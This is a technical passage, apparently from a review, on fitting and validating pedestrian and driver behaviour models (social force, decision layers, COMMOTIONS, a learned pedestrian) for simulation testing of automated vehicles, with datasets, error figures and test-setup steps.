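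The method also hides faults because the recorded neighbours cannot react. Suppose two people walked towards each other and each stepped 30 cm aside. In the fitting run, the recorded person steps aside whatever the simulated one does. Parameters that make the simulated person react too weakly still produce at least half the real clearance, so they score better than they should. Once both people follow the model, both react too weakly and they may collide. Parameters can also fail in the opposite direction. Kretz's condition is stricter for two people approaching each other, so a pedestrian who walks smoothly among recorded neighbours may oscillate among simulated ones.

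Recorded cars cannot react to simulated road users, so after fitting the parameters, an engineer should rerun the held-out scenes from the recorded starting positions, with the model controlling every pedestrian and driver.

### A vehicle and a group of pedestrians

Yang and colleagues followed most of this procedure for their crowd model, in which the force from a car reaches further ahead as the car speeds up. They staged encounters in a car park at Ohio State University and filmed them with a drone. Eighty trajectories came from scenes without a vehicle, in which two groups walked through each other in opposite directions. Another 96 came from scenes in which a small vehicle, 2.2 m long and 1.2 m wide, approached a group from behind, the front or the side.

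The team first tuned the parameters by hand until the simulations looked reasonable, then improved them using a genetic algorithm with a population of 200 parameter sets. The algorithm fitted 16 parameters for how pedestrians move and avoid each other, using only the scenes without the vehicle. The team then held those 16 fixed and fitted 12 more for the response to the vehicle. Fitting all 28 together would have allowed the search to compensate for a fault in the vehicle force by changing how pedestrians avoid each other. A run of 25 generations took about 12 hours on a desktop computer.

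The mean squared error was 1.00 m² without the vehicle and 4.19 m² with it, which corresponds to typical position errors of 1.0 m and 2.0 m. The simulated pedestrians avoid the vehicle, but the 2.0 m error is larger than the vehicle's width, so the model is a poor basis for measuring how closely the vehicle passes them.

Even these errors are probably too low, because the program took each destination from where the real person had ended up, and the team validated the model on the same scenes it had used for fitting. The article gives one parameter as 0.001577598 without a margin of error, so the seven significant digits are not evidence of precision.

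Yang and colleagues acknowledge that every simulated pedestrian had the same parameters, that most participants were students, and that the vehicle's speed averaged 3 m/s and varied little. They also suspect that approaches from the front, back and side need different parameters. Because errors build up along a path, they suggest scoring fixed-length sections of a trajectory instead of the whole.

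### Recordings available now

Most large driving datasets come from sensors on cars and contain many vehicles on ordinary roads but few close encounters with pedestrians. The main datasets for crossings and shared spaces are smaller. *On the Generalizability of Motion Models for Road Users* (Johora, Yang and colleagues, 2021) used three of them, and a fourth appeared in 2026. The table's counts for CITR and DUT cover the scenes extracted for the 2021 paper.

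| Dataset | Place and method | Pedestrians | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBS | Shared street in Hamburg, fixed camera | 1,115 | 331 |
| CITR | Staged encounters in Ohio, drone | 208 | 26 |
| DUT | University campus in Dalian, China, drone | 607 | 39 |
| PINNS | Four sites in several countries, surveillance cameras | 457 | 189 |

*A Pedestrian–Vehicle Interaction Benchmark and Annotation Framework for Unstructured Scenes* (Peng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a new dataset, PINNS, built from more than 6,000 minutes of public surveillance video recorded by day and night and in sun, rain and snow. The cameras had not been calibrated, so the team matched 10 to 15 points in each site's image to a satellite map and used them to convert pixels into positions on the ground. Software produced the initial trajectories, and people corrected them frame by frame.

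The positions are off by 0.28 m on average. With the 0.3 m range from the 1995 model, an error of that size in the distance between two people changes the repulsion by a factor of 2.5. The real effect should be smaller, because the team expects neighbouring points to have similar errors, which largely cancel when the program computes a distance. The team also left out stationary objects, so anyone fitting a force model has to add the parked cars that people were walking around.

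PINNS includes a benchmark result for Trajectron++, a learned model that predicted 4.8 seconds of each trajectory from the preceding 3.2 seconds. Its average error was 0.96 m for pedestrians and 1.90 m for vehicles. On five older recordings of pedestrians without vehicles, its error was between 0.22 m and 0.71 m. Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to the complexity of encounters between people and cars, though less accurate position data may also contribute. A social force model should be tested on the same task, without each person's final position as an input.

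All four datasets mostly show slow traffic in places where people and cars mix, so they are not enough to determine how a pedestrian at a kerb judges a car doing 50 km/h.

### Moving a fitted model to another place

AV developers often want to test in a city for which there are no recordings. In *On Intercultural Transferability and Calibration of Heterogeneous Shared Space Motion Models*, Johora and Müller (2022) examined whether parameters from one place work in another. Their shared-space model combines social forces with game theory. They extracted 104 encounters from the Hamburg recordings, using 66% to calibrate the model and 34% to validate it, and then applied the model to a shared space in China.

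The Hamburg model had difficulty reproducing how people moved in China. The team then analysed the Chinese recordings, added the local social norms to the model and reached an accuracy they considered satisfactory. The model's structure could therefore be reused, but the fitted version had to be adapted using recordings from the new place. The study is therefore of little help to a developer who has no such recordings.

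Johora and colleagues later made one model for Hamburg, Dalian and Ohio and refitted its parameters at each site. The values for a car's repulsion of a pedestrian differed greatly between sites. The last column gives the published formula's result with each site's values, for a pedestrian facing the car with a clearance of 1 m.

| Site | Strength | Range | Push at 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg | 11.7 | 0.91 m | 3.9 m/s² |
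| Ohio | 1.5 | 0.69 m | 0.35 m/s² |
| Dalian | 4.5 | 0.27 m | 0.11 m/s² |

The push in Hamburg is 35 times as strong as in Dalian. Some of this difference is probably real, because road users in Dalian kept smaller distances, which the team interprets as a cultural difference. But the search may also have returned different combinations of strength and range that fit about equally well.

The game's parameters are even harder to compare. In Dalian, four of the ten were zero, including the one for whether a car has already stopped for someone else. But the team fitted the Hamburg game to decisions they read off the video by hand, and the other two games, including Dalian's, to positions. The zeros could therefore come from the change in place or the change in error measure.

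Driver models have the same problem. *Agentic discovery of interpretable car-following law from multi-source trajectory data* (2026) fitted one car-following formula to three sets of recordings, and the best-fitting parameters differed between the sets.

### Faster searches and whole traffic streams

An evolutionary search is slow because it uses only the score of each parameter set. With 200 parameter sets per generation and 25 generations, it runs all the fitting scenes about 5,000 times. A gradient shows which way to change every parameter at once. The obvious way to compute one is to change each parameter slightly and rerun the simulation, which takes 29 runs per step for 28 parameters.

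Lester and Nguyen (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent for Traffic and Pedestrian Models via Neural Networks*, compute the whole gradient of the error in two runs, however many parameters there are. Their program runs the simulation forwards, then solves a second set of equations backwards in time to trace how the error at each moment depends on what happened earlier.

Lester and Nguyen applied this to several models, including a social force model with eight pedestrians and a simulated time of two minutes. After 12,000 steps, the typical position error was 0.12 m, which is not comparable to the 2.0 m reported by Yang and colleagues. Lester and Nguyen list noisy data, held-out trajectories and real recordings as future work.

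Gradient-based fitting also requires the model's output to change smoothly with its parameters, but a crossing threshold makes the output jump. If a car's TTA is 3.0 s, lowering the threshold from 4.0 s to 3.5 s changes nothing, while lowering it from 3.1 s to 2.9 s makes the pedestrian cross. An engineer can fit the forces with gradients and fit the threshold separately, using the gaps that people accepted and rejected.

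Hu and colleagues calibrate both individual encounters and the traffic as a whole, because a model fitted only to individual vehicles or only to traffic counts can get the other level wrong. They use data that an AV's own sensors recorded during half an hour on a 10.15 km expressway route in Changchun, China.

In the first stage, the program adjusts how many vehicles enter from each road until the AV's average speed and the density of the traffic match the recording. Trying every combination of 12 inflows at four levels each would take almost 17 million simulations, so the team used a table of 64 combinations in which each level of each inflow appears equally often. In the second stage, the program varies 20 behaviour parameters in another 64 combinations, picks the ten that affect the error most and passes them to a genetic algorithm. This stage compares following times, the gaps in which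 vehicles change lanes, and how often other vehicles cut in front of the AV.

The paper's results section reports that the total error for individual vehicles was 83.53% lower than with a method that fits only the traffic flow, but its conclusion gives the reduction as 96.88%. Nearly all the improvement was in lane changes and cut-ins, and following times did not improve significantly. The second stage partly undid the first by worsening two of the four measures of traffic flow, because drivers who keep a longer distance reduce the number of vehicles the road can carry. The remaining errors ranged from 9.0% to 27.4%.

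The study did not include pedestrians, but the same sequence of steps would suit a busy crossing. An engineer could first match the simulated numbers of arriving pedestrians and cars to the recorded numbers, then fit how they respond to each other, and finally check the arrivals and waiting times again.

### When different parameters fit equally well

Strength and range are the best-known example. Johansson and colleagues found that, for each of their videos, widely different combinations of the two performed almost equally well. Their best estimates for the distance-only version were a strength of 0.42 ± 0.26 m/s² and a range of 1.65 ± 1.01 m. Because so many combinations performed well, they were able to choose values that worked in all three videos.

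In a vehicle test, the choice can decide whether there is a collision. Suppose people in the recordings always kept between 1 and 2 m away from cars. Two sets of parameters for the force from a car then look much the same:

| Clearance | Strength 2.0 m/s², range 1.0 m | Strength 4.0 m/s², range 0.68 m |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 0.27 m/s² | 0.21 m/s² |
| 1.5 m | 0.45 m/s² | 0.44 m/s² |
| 1.0 m | 0.74 m/s² | 0.92 m/s² |
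| 0.5 m | 1.21 m/s² | 1.92 m/s² |
| 0 m | 2.00 m/s² | 4.00 m/s² |

Between 1 and 2 m, the forces differ by at most 0.18 m/s². Over a full second, that difference would move a pedestrian by only 9 cm, well below the position error in PINNS. When an average pedestrian walks straight at a stopped car, the goal force rises to 2.68 m/s² as they slow to a stop, so they walk into the car with the first parameter set but settle 27 cm away from it with the second. The recordings can't be used to tell which is right, because nobody in them came that close to a car.

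The equation itself can also make a parameter impossible to determine. Lester and Nguyen generated car trajectories with a vehicle length of 5 m, then used their program to estimate the length from those trajectories. The estimate was 4.17 m, although the data contained no noise. One likely reason is that the length appears in the equation only as a divisor of the drivers' reaction strength, so a shorter car with a weaker reaction moves in exactly the same way.

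Averaging across pedestrians causes a different problem. Suppose half of all pedestrians will cross if the car is at least 2 s away, and the other half need 5 s. A fit with a single threshold might give 3.5 s. When a car is 3 s away, half of the real pedestrians would step out, but none of the simulated ones do. The AV is therefore never tested on the most dangerous crossings, which start when it is less than 3.5 s away.

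To preserve such differences, Johora and colleagues fitted parameters to each pedestrian separately, grouped similar people and gave each group its own values. In Hamburg, the repulsion from cars had ranges of 0.1 m, 0.2 m and 0.7 m for the three groups. The single set of parameters for everyone had a range of 0.91 m, longer than any group's. With a car 1 m away, this single set gives a push close to that of the most cautious group, while the other two groups would barely react.

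Using groups made little difference to position error. Compared with the single set, the best grouping reduced the pedestrians' average error by 1% in Hamburg, 5% in Ohio and 9% in Dalian. Extra parameters nearly always improve the fit to the scenes used to set them, and the team describes no held-out scenes for this comparison. The better reason for using groups is that a test needs both bold and cautious people.

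Near-collisions are too rare to influence an ordinary fit. If one pedestrian in 200 has to jump back or run, a dataset the size of PINNS (457 pedestrians) would contain about two such cases. If the model misplaced both by 3 m instead of 1 m, the average error over the whole dataset would rise by less than 1 cm. A held-out third of the data would contain no such pedestrian almost half the time, so validation might not reveal the problem either.

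*Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Driver Interactions* (2026) tests whether the recordings determine each fitted parameter. For 120 drivers in 60 recorded encounters, the researchers set each parameter in turn to nine values across its search range, kept the others at their fitted values and reran the model. If the error hardly changes, the recordings do not determine that parameter. The recordings did not determine one weight because its term was rarely active in them, although it mattered in simulation. A speed parameter had little effect on the fit when the model was given each driver's end point, which already fixed the time of arrival. Without the end point, it affected the fit more than any other parameter. The pedestrian fits described above also took their destinations from the recordings, so they may have the same weakness.

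An engineer who varies one parameter at a time can still miss a trade-off such as the one between strength and range, because changing either alone makes the fit worse. The engineer should vary those two together and keep several combinations that fit about equally well. Running the AV test with each combination shows whether the choice matters. If the car passes with one set and hits the pedestrian with another, the engineer needs recordings of closer encounters, or a staged experiment that can produce them safely.

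## Checking whether the simulated people behave like real ones

A model can follow its recordings closely and still produce pedestrians who walk into cars. Researchers check realism in three ways, and a model that does well in one may do badly in another:

- They look for crowd patterns, such as people sorting themselves into lanes.
- They measure the distance between simulated and recorded paths.
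- They look for known patterns in encounters with vehicles, such as people crossing more often when a car will take longer to arrive.

Crowd patterns are the weakest evidence that simulated pedestrians are realistic enough for a vehicle test, because very different rules produce the same lanes of pedestrians. Path error is the most common measure, but it can also be misleading.

### Good paths, bad behaviour

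Korbmacher, Dang and Tordeux (2023), in *Predicting pedestrian trajectories at different densities*, compared a social force model with two neural networks and ORCA, a method that picks a collision-free velocity for each person. They used about 1,500 trajectories recorded outdoors and about 3,100 from a laboratory corridor, and predicted up to 4.8 seconds of walking.

The neural networks came closer than the force model to the recorded paths at almost every density, but their simulated people collided more often. In dense crowds, the force model's share of collisions was closest to that in the recordings. ORCA produced no collisions, but its pedestrians froze above two people per square metre, and its longer predictions were far from the real paths.

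Even the recordings of real people contained "collisions". The program treated each person as a circle of fixed radius and counted a collision whenever two circles overlapped, but friends often walk close enough together for that to happen. A simulation should therefore not aim for zero collisions by this measure.

Learned models can also be trained to produce fewer collisions. When Korbmacher and colleagues penalised short times to collision during training, collisions at low density fell by half without an increase in path error. *Social LSTM with Dynamic Occupancy Modeling for Realistic Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction* (Alia, Chraibi and Seyfried, 2025) used a penalty based on the space each person occupies, which reduced collisions by up to 31% and average position error by 5%.

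Simulated drivers show the same mismatch. CATK had the smallest path error of the learned traffic models that Zhang and colleagues tested. It caused 0.0095 collisions with the AV per scenario when it controlled every vehicle, including the AV. When the AV followed its own path, CATK caused 0.1426, fifteen times as many. A model that also controls the AV can use the AV's next move to steer the other cars around it. Ranking by path error would also put CTG ahead of MTR (1.94 m against 2.55 m), although CTG caused 0.62 collisions per scenario and MTR caused 0.15.

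*Beyond RMSE* (2022) confirmed several patterns in recordings of highway drivers and then tested three learned models for them. The models reproduced the tendency of the leading car to pass the merging point first, but did poorly on subtler patterns, such as changing lanes as a courtesy. The paper concluded that it is hard to tell from an overall path error in what ways a model is human-like.

*Agent-Based Modeling for Predicting Pedestrian Trajectories Around an Autonomous Vehicle* (Prédhumeau, Mancheva and colleagues, 2022) points out that path error can be lower for a simulated collision than for realistic behaviour. Suppose a real pedestrian stops at the edge of a car's path. One simulated pedestrian walks 1.5 m further and is hit. Another runs across safely and ends up 6 m further on. The first has a quarter of the second's error, even though real people do run across.

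### Ten crossing behaviours

To test a simulated pedestrian against real behaviour, Ruofeng Wang and colleagues, who trained the one in *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, collected ten crossing behaviours from earlier studies. The table compares these behaviours with a plain force model. In that model, a pedestrian with a destination across the road is subject to the 1995 goal force and the car's push from the multi-state model, but doesn't use the multi-state model's rule for deciding when to cross. The last column is derived from the equations, not from an experiment.

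| Behaviour | What people do | Plain force model |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitation | Slow down or pause before stepping out, more often in dense traffic | Only as a side effect, such as oscillation |
| Impatience | Accept shorter gaps after a long wait | No |
| Effect of TTA | Cross more often when the TTA is longer | Right direction, far too weak |
| Effect of speed on gap acceptance | At equal TTA, cross more often in front of the faster car | Right direction, far too weak |
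| Effect of speed on trust in a yielding car | Start sooner when the braking car approaches slowly | Wrong direction |
| Effect of stopping distance | Start sooner when the car stops further away | Right direction, far too weak |
| Aborting | Step into the road, then return to the kerb | Only with a stronger push |
| Evasive movement | Run forward or step back when in danger | No running; stepping back only with a stronger push |
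| One-stage crossing | Cross all lanes at once in light traffic | Yes |
| Rolling crossing | Cross lane by lane in heavy traffic | No |

The car's repulsive force is so weak that, in practice, the simulated pedestrian steps out whatever the TTA. A car travelling at 30 km/h with a TTA of 3.0 s is 25 m away. At that distance, its force on the pedestrian is about 10⁻²⁸ m/s², compared with a goal force of 2.68 m/s² on a pedestrian setting off. The car's force reaches a tenth of the goal force only when the clearance falls to 0.86 m, which the car covers in 0.1 s.

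A longer range alone would not fix this, because the force points in the wrong direction. If the car's nearest point is 25 m up the road and 1.5 m to the side, only 6% of the car's force pushes the pedestrian back from the road. To cancel the goal force at the kerb, the car's total force would have to be about 45 m/s², and nearly all of it would push the pedestrian along the pavement.

The effect of speed on gap acceptance at least has the right sign, because at equal TTA the faster car is further away and so repels the pedestrian less. But the sign is wrong when cars yield. If two cars start with the same TTA and brake evenly to a stop at the same point, the slower car is closer throughout the approach and so repels the pedestrian more, although real people start crossing sooner in front of it. Making the force depend on TTA instead of distance would not help with gap acceptance, because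 two cars with equal TTA would repel equally and speed would have no effect.

Changing the strength and range of the force does not close two of the gaps. The model calculates the force from current positions and, in some versions, velocities. It cannot produce impatience, because a pedestrian who has waited for a minute gets the same acceleration as one who has just arrived. It also cannot represent an immediate response to braking. If two cars are 20 m away at 8 m/s and one has just begun to brake at 2 m/s², both exert the same force on the pedestrian. One second later, the braking car is only 1 m farther away than the other.

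The remaining entries depend more on the parameters. With these values the push never exceeds 2.5 m/s², so even a car at zero clearance cannot make a standing pedestrian retreat, though a stronger force could. Pedestrians cannot run under the 1995 speed cap of 1.74 m/s, but those in the 2026 model run at 3.0 m/s. Forces can also stop a pedestrian partway across the road, but they do so wherever they balance, which may be in the middle of a lane.

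A fault in the model can be mistaken for realistic hesitation. Ruofeng Wang and colleagues count a stop or a brief backward movement before the road as hesitation. A force-based pedestrian who oscillates at the kerb because of the problem Kretz described would meet that definition.

Their comparison of existing models does not include a social force model. The most similar one it includes is CARLA's own pedestrian model, which they credit with three of the ten behaviours: hesitation, aborting and one-stage crossing.

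The checklist is uncertain in places. Its claim that people accept more gaps in front of faster cars rests on only some studies. *Wait or cross?* (2026) reviews a field study from Babol, Iran, in which people were more likely to accept a gap when vehicles were slower. The two results may be compatible, because speed on real roads varies with other conditions, such as the type of road. The same field study supports the entry on impatience, since people became more likely to accept a gap the longer they had waited. The review also supports the entry on rolling crossings, which were more common in heavy traffic among 546 pedestrians observed in Dhaka.

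### Adding decisions to a force model

Prédhumeau and colleagues published a direct test of a force model against a list of behaviours. They compared it with the same model plus a layer that makes decisions. At each time step, the decision layer does the following:

1. It extends the car's path at its current speed and the pedestrian's path at their preferred speed. If the two will not come dangerously close within 5 seconds, the usual forces apply.
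2. If the car is coming from in front or behind, within 25° of the pedestrian's line of walking, the pedestrian turns sharply out of its way.
3. If the car is coming from the side, the program works out who will arrive first. It uses the angle between the pedestrian's walking direction and the car. If this angle is growing, the pedestrian will arrive first and runs at two to three times their normal speed. If it is shrinking, the car will arrive first and the pedestrian stops.
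4. If the angle changes by less than 0.1 radians (about 6°) per second, the order is unclear and the pedestrian hesitates. Someone who had decided to stop now steps back, and someone already running keeps running. Anyone else chooses at random between running and stopping.

The program carries out these decisions by changing the forces. To stop a pedestrian, it switches off the social force and reverses the goal force. Members of a group decide together, but they separate if a collision is imminent.

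The team recreated a scene from the Dalian campus recordings, with 28 pedestrians and one car, and ran it 20 times with each model to see which behaviours appeared.

| Behaviour in the recordings | Force model | Force model with decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up to cross | Yes | Yes |
| Running to cross | No | Yes |
| Slowing down to let the car pass | Yes | Yes |
| Stopping without sliding sideways | No | Yes |
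| Hesitating and stepping back | Yes | Yes |
| Staying in a group without hitting the car | No | Yes |

The force model did better here than the derivation for a distance-based force suggests. One reason is that the range of its forces depends on relative speed, and cars exert a stronger force than pedestrians do. Its pedestrians still could not run or stop cleanly, which agrees with the derivation. The list has only six entries, none about impatience or responses to braking, and the team judged them by watching.

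The team compared the two models numerically on the staged encounters with a golf cart in Ohio. They fitted five parameters of the decision layer by trying 486 combinations, and kept four of the 16 encounters for the final test. The two models did not differ significantly in their errors for position, speed or direction after 5 seconds. The decision layer predicted how close people came to the vehicle significantly better in three of the four encounters, all but the one in which the vehicle approached from behind.

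With the decision layer, the collision rate fell from 2.19% to 0.16%. Given eight pedestrians, four encounters and 20 repetitions, those rates match 14 and 1 of 640 simulated pedestrians. The evidence that the layer reduces collisions is convincing, because 13 of the 14 collisions happened in encounters from the side, where the layer adds running and stopping. The size of the reduction is less certain, since all 640 cases are repetitions of four encounters. The comparison also favoured the decision layer, because the team searched systematically for the layer's parameters but set the car's repulsive force by hand.

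These results are another case in which path error does not capture an important difference between models. Final positions alone gave no reason to prefer either model, but the simulated pedestrians in one of them walked into the vehicle far more often.

The layer was less accurate on new data. Without refitting it, the team applied it to 19 encounters that the sensors of a full-sized car had recorded in Nantes. The average position error rose from 0.89 m to 1.21 m, and the error in the closest distance to the vehicle rose from 0.71 m to 1.93 m, which is more than the width of most cars. Simulated pedestrians collided with the car in 0.35% of cases. Differences in culture and vehicle size may explain part of the error, as may people and parked cars missing from the sensor data. The team gave no results for the plain force model in Nantes, so it is unclear how much of the layer's advantage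 carried over.

The layer fills several gaps in the checklist but not all of them. Its pedestrians assume that the car will keep its current speed, so they notice braking only once the car has slowed. They also do not become impatient.

### Modelling what people see and want

Another approach replaces the forces with a model of how people choose. Lin, Srinivasan and colleagues (2021), in *A Utility Maximization Model of Pedestrian and Driver Interactions*, gave each road user a score for every possible change of speed:

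utility = *k*₁ · speed − *k*₂ · speed² − *k*₃ · acceleration² − collision cost

A pedestrian can change speed by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 m/s, and each change takes 0.3 s. The program predicts the situation after each possible change and picks the change with the highest utility. For a pedestrian, the collision penalty applies only on a collision course and grows as the time to collision shrinks.

This model has much in common with a social force model. Without the collision and acceleration costs, the slope of the utility with respect to speed is 2*k*₂ · (desired speed − current speed), where the desired speed is *k*₁ / (2*k*₂). This is the goal force in another notation. With *k*₁ = 1 and *k*₂ = 0.38, the desired speed is 1.32 m/s, almost the same as the 1995 average. The models differ mainly in how a road user turns this pull toward the desired speed into movement. In one version of Lin's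 model, noisy evidence for a change of speed has to build up to a threshold before the pedestrian acts, so the same pedestrian does not always act at the same moment.

A cautious simulated pedestrian needed a gap of at least 3.96 s to cross safely in front of a driver who ignored them. In an earlier experiment, people switched from waiting to crossing at gaps between 3 and 4 s. In a comparison with 20 people in virtual reality, the model mostly crossed after the car when the gap was 2.29 s and before it when the gap was 6.87 s, as people did. At 4.58 s, people were fairly evenly split, but the model seldom waited for the car.

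For drivers, the agreement is weaker than it looks, because the two figures count different things. The driver accelerated in 72% of the simulated encounters, while 73% of drivers in a field study either accelerated or kept the same speed. Lin and colleagues had also lowered the penalty on drivers' speed to make them more assertive. Another weakness is that everyone in the model assumes others will keep moving as they are, so a pedestrian cannot form a belief about whether a driver intends to yield.

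Markkula, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining human interactions on the road*, added such beliefs. The result is the COMMOTIONS model used in the Leeds test. The team began with five patterns that earlier studies had observed between drivers and pedestrians:

- Drivers who yield often brake harder than necessary and stop short, which encourages the pedestrian to cross.
- Drivers who do not yield may speed up to assert priority.
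- Pedestrians slow down before crossing in front of a yielding car.
- Pedestrians also slow down before crossing in front of a car that is not yielding.
- Pedestrians often start to cross before a yielding car has stopped.

The team then built the model from separate parts and looked for the simplest version that produced all five patterns. They tested 36 versions without random noise, each with up to 100,000 parameter sets, and then versions with noise.

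| Version | Patterns it could produce |
|---|---|
| Looks 0.5 s ahead | Slowing for a yielding car; starting before the car has stopped |
| Also estimates what the other person will do | In some versions, slowing for a car that is not yielding; never stopping short or asserting priority |
| Values the whole encounter and how its own actions affect the other person | All except slowing for a car that is not yielding |
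| Also sees the other person's position imperfectly | All five |

A driver who looks only half a second ahead sees no benefit in braking harder than necessary, but one who considers the whole encounter can work out that braking harder encourages the pedestrian to cross sooner, so the driver loses less time.

Imperfect vision also explains why pedestrians hesitate. A pedestrian is as likely to overestimate a car's time to arrival (TTA) as to underestimate it. If the car arrives later than estimated, crossing is slightly safer than it seemed, but if it arrives sooner, the pedestrian may be hit. Slowing down is therefore the better choice while the pedestrian is unsure. Adding the same amount of noise to the pedestrian's decisions instead of their vision did not produce this hesitation.

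The complete model also combines successive observations into an estimate of the car's position and speed, and accumulates evidence before acting. The team compared versions of the model with an experiment in which 60 people crossed a virtual road 7,200 times. People tended to cross either soon after the first car had passed or when a yielding second car had almost stopped. Only versions with both parts reproduced these two peaks in crossing times.

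Since that experiment helped to choose the final version of the model, a second experiment served as the independent test. In it, 32 drivers and 32 pedestrians met in pairs in two connected simulators, with and without a zebra crossing. The car was 3 to 7 s away when the pedestrian heard the signal to step up to the kerb. The model was not fitted to any of these 1,280 encounters, yet it predicted well how often the pedestrian went first in each condition.

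This is better evidence than a good fit, because the model had to predict the behaviour of new people, and the two simulated road users were reacting to each other. But the team excluded parameter sets in which a simulated person got stuck, and an engineer who uses the model has to do the same. The simulated drivers also asserted their priority less than real drivers do. *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model for autonomous vehicle control* (Wang, Dogar and colleagues, 2026) cites this experiment as validation for using COMMOTIONS in the Leeds test. The experiment had human drivers, so it did not test how people respond to an AV that brakes in an unfamiliar way.

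None of the 36 versions was a social force model, but the one with a 0.5 s lookahead has a similar weakness because it does not account for the later consequences of its actions. Its failure supports the case against using forces alone, but it does not show how a force model with a decision layer would have performed.

### The learned pedestrian of 2026

Ruofeng Wang and colleagues' model covers the most behaviours. They gave a simulated pedestrian four actions (stop, walk, run and step back) and trained it by trial and error in CARLA. The pedestrian received 40 points for getting across and lost 120 for a collision, with smaller penalties for delay, near misses and running. Its input included at most two approaching vehicles per lane, with errors in their distances, and it could change its action only every 0.3 s.

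The team reported that all ten behaviours appeared without separate rules for each. For several of them, they measured how the odds changed with each step from light to medium to heavy traffic:

| Behaviour | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Hesitation | 11.7 |
| Aborting a crossing | 2.8 |
| Stepping back | 2.3 |
| Rolling crossing | 2.3 |
| Running | 1.1 |

The result for running is weak, and it does not reach the usual 5% level of statistical significance.

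The team's measure of traffic is also a problem because it depends on how long an episode lasts. An episode counted as heavy traffic if at least eight vehicles passed within 15 m of the crossing before it ended, which happened only when the pedestrian got across, collided with a vehicle or reached the 60-second limit. If a pedestrian hesitates, the episode lasts longer, more vehicles pass, and it is more likely to count as heavy traffic. This rule could produce a trend even if traffic had no effect on the pedestrian. Classifying the traffic before the pedestrian arrives would avoid the problem.

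The test of impatience has a similar weakness. The team presented the same gap repeatedly and plotted the share of runs in which the pedestrian had crossed by each moment. That share rises over time even if the pedestrian's patience never changes. For example, a pedestrian with a constant 10% chance of accepting each gap will have crossed in 65% of runs after ten gaps. The simulated pedestrian may still be impatient, since the model's inputs include the time spent waiting and it is penalized for delay. To show this, the team would have to measure how often pedestrians who are still waiting accept the gap as their wait grows longer.

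The tests of TTA, vehicle speed and yielding are more convincing because the team controlled the approaching vehicles. With 100 trials per condition, the simulated pedestrian's choices changed in the same direction as those of people in an earlier experiment. The exact times differed, partly because the simulated pedestrian started from a different position.

In 10,000 episodes of ordinary simulated traffic, the new model's pedestrian got across in 82.3%, never crossed in 10.2% and collided with a vehicle in 7.5%. This is a clear improvement on CARLA's own pedestrian, which collided in 23.3% of 2,000 episodes, but the collision rate is still far higher than on real roads. This is probably partly because the team had switched off the drivers' yielding to pedestrians for the training. On a map not used in the original training, the collision rate was 9.5%, and further training there reduced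 it to 8.2%.

These rates are not comparable with the 2.19% for the force model of Prédhumeau and colleagues, because the pedestrians in that model met a slow golf cart in a car park. A fair comparison would test both models at the same crossing with the same traffic.

### Where force models hold up

Force models have four advantages that matter in practice: speed, transparency, crowds and the ease of adding decisions.

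The model of Prédhumeau and colleagues simulated 100 pedestrians around an AV in real time on an ordinary computer, updating 25 times a second. This speed is useful for simulating a busy square or searching through millions of runs. It matters less for a test with one pedestrian, where a slower model may be fast enough.

When a simulated pedestrian does something strange, an engineer using a transparent model can look up which rule made the pedestrian run and which angle triggered it. With the 2026 model, the engineer can read the rewards but has to work out how the trained network turned them into a particular step. COMMOTIONS is somewhere in between, because each part has a psychological meaning but an action may result from several parts working together.

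The force model has the stronger evidence for crowds around a vehicle. COMMOTIONS was tested with one driver and one pedestrian at a time, and Ruofeng Wang and colleagues list interaction between several pedestrians as future work. The results of Korbmacher and colleagues also favour force models in dense crowds when collisions matter more than exact paths, although their recordings contained no vehicles.

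Decision layers can repair most of the gaps in the checklist. The layer by Prédhumeau and colleagues adds running and clean stops, and the model by Crosato and colleagues already responds to braking. An engineer could add impatience by lowering the gap threshold as the pedestrian waits, and could add rolling crossings by placing a temporary destination between lanes. Each addition has parameters that need to be set from data. Lowering the threshold by an arbitrary amount per second, for example, produces impatience, but not necessarily as much as real people have.

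The case against using a plain force model at a street crossing is therefore strong. Its equation has no memory and takes no account of braking, and the experiment with the decision layer found that the plain model lacked some behaviours and produced extra collisions. The case against a force model with a good decision layer is much weaker, because none of these studies compared one with COMMOTIONS or the 2026 model. For a single pedestrian and a single car, COMMOTIONS has the best support, because it predicted encounters that were not used to build it.

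An engineer does not need all ten behaviours for every test. If the AV always holds its speed, the effects of TTA and speed matter most. If it yields, the pedestrian also has to respond in the right direction to braking and stopping distance. The same checks are worth running on a simulated pedestrian that ignores cars and on one that decides at random. If either passes a check, that check cannot show that a model is realistic.

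## Testing an automated vehicle against the simulated people

Once a pedestrian model has passed the checks that matter for a test, the engineer has to put it on a road with the AV. The work has seven steps:

1. Choose a simulator that can run the part of the AV's software under test.
2. Connect the pedestrian model, so that it receives the vehicles' movements and the AV's sensors can detect the pedestrian.
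3. Set the update rates of the vehicle and the pedestrian.
4. Choose the scenarios: the road, the speeds and the moments at which people appear.
5. Vary the people.
6. Measure safety, comfort and delay.
7. Repeat each scenario often enough to tell a real difference from chance.

CARLA produces simulated camera and lidar data, so it can test a complete driving system at one crossing. SUMO simulates the traffic of whole cities in less detail. *PedSUMO* (Colley, Czymmeck and colleagues, 2024) extends SUMO with pedestrians who sometimes ignore an AV's right of way. The program multiplies a base probability by factors such as waiting time, street width and vehicle size, then draws a random number to decide whether the pedestrian crosses. Pedestrians who start crossing ignore all vehicles until they reach the other side. This is enough to study how AVs affect traffic across a city, but not how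 people respond when a particular AV brakes. Colley and colleagues warn that the simulation may not accurately represent how pedestrians and AVs interact.

The second and third steps usually run in a loop. The program reads the vehicles' positions and speeds, runs the pedestrian model, writes the pedestrian's new position into the simulator, and then advances the simulator. A force model takes several short time steps for each one the simulator takes. The simulator has to wait for the pedestrian model, because otherwise a slow computer makes the pedestrian react late and the AV's result depends on the hardware. The update rate also limits how precisely the engineer can measure the result. A car at 30 km/h travels 83 cm in 0.1 s, and a PET measured in 0.1 s steps can be off by almost 0.1 s, so a result of 1.45 s is not clearly below a limit of 1.5 s.

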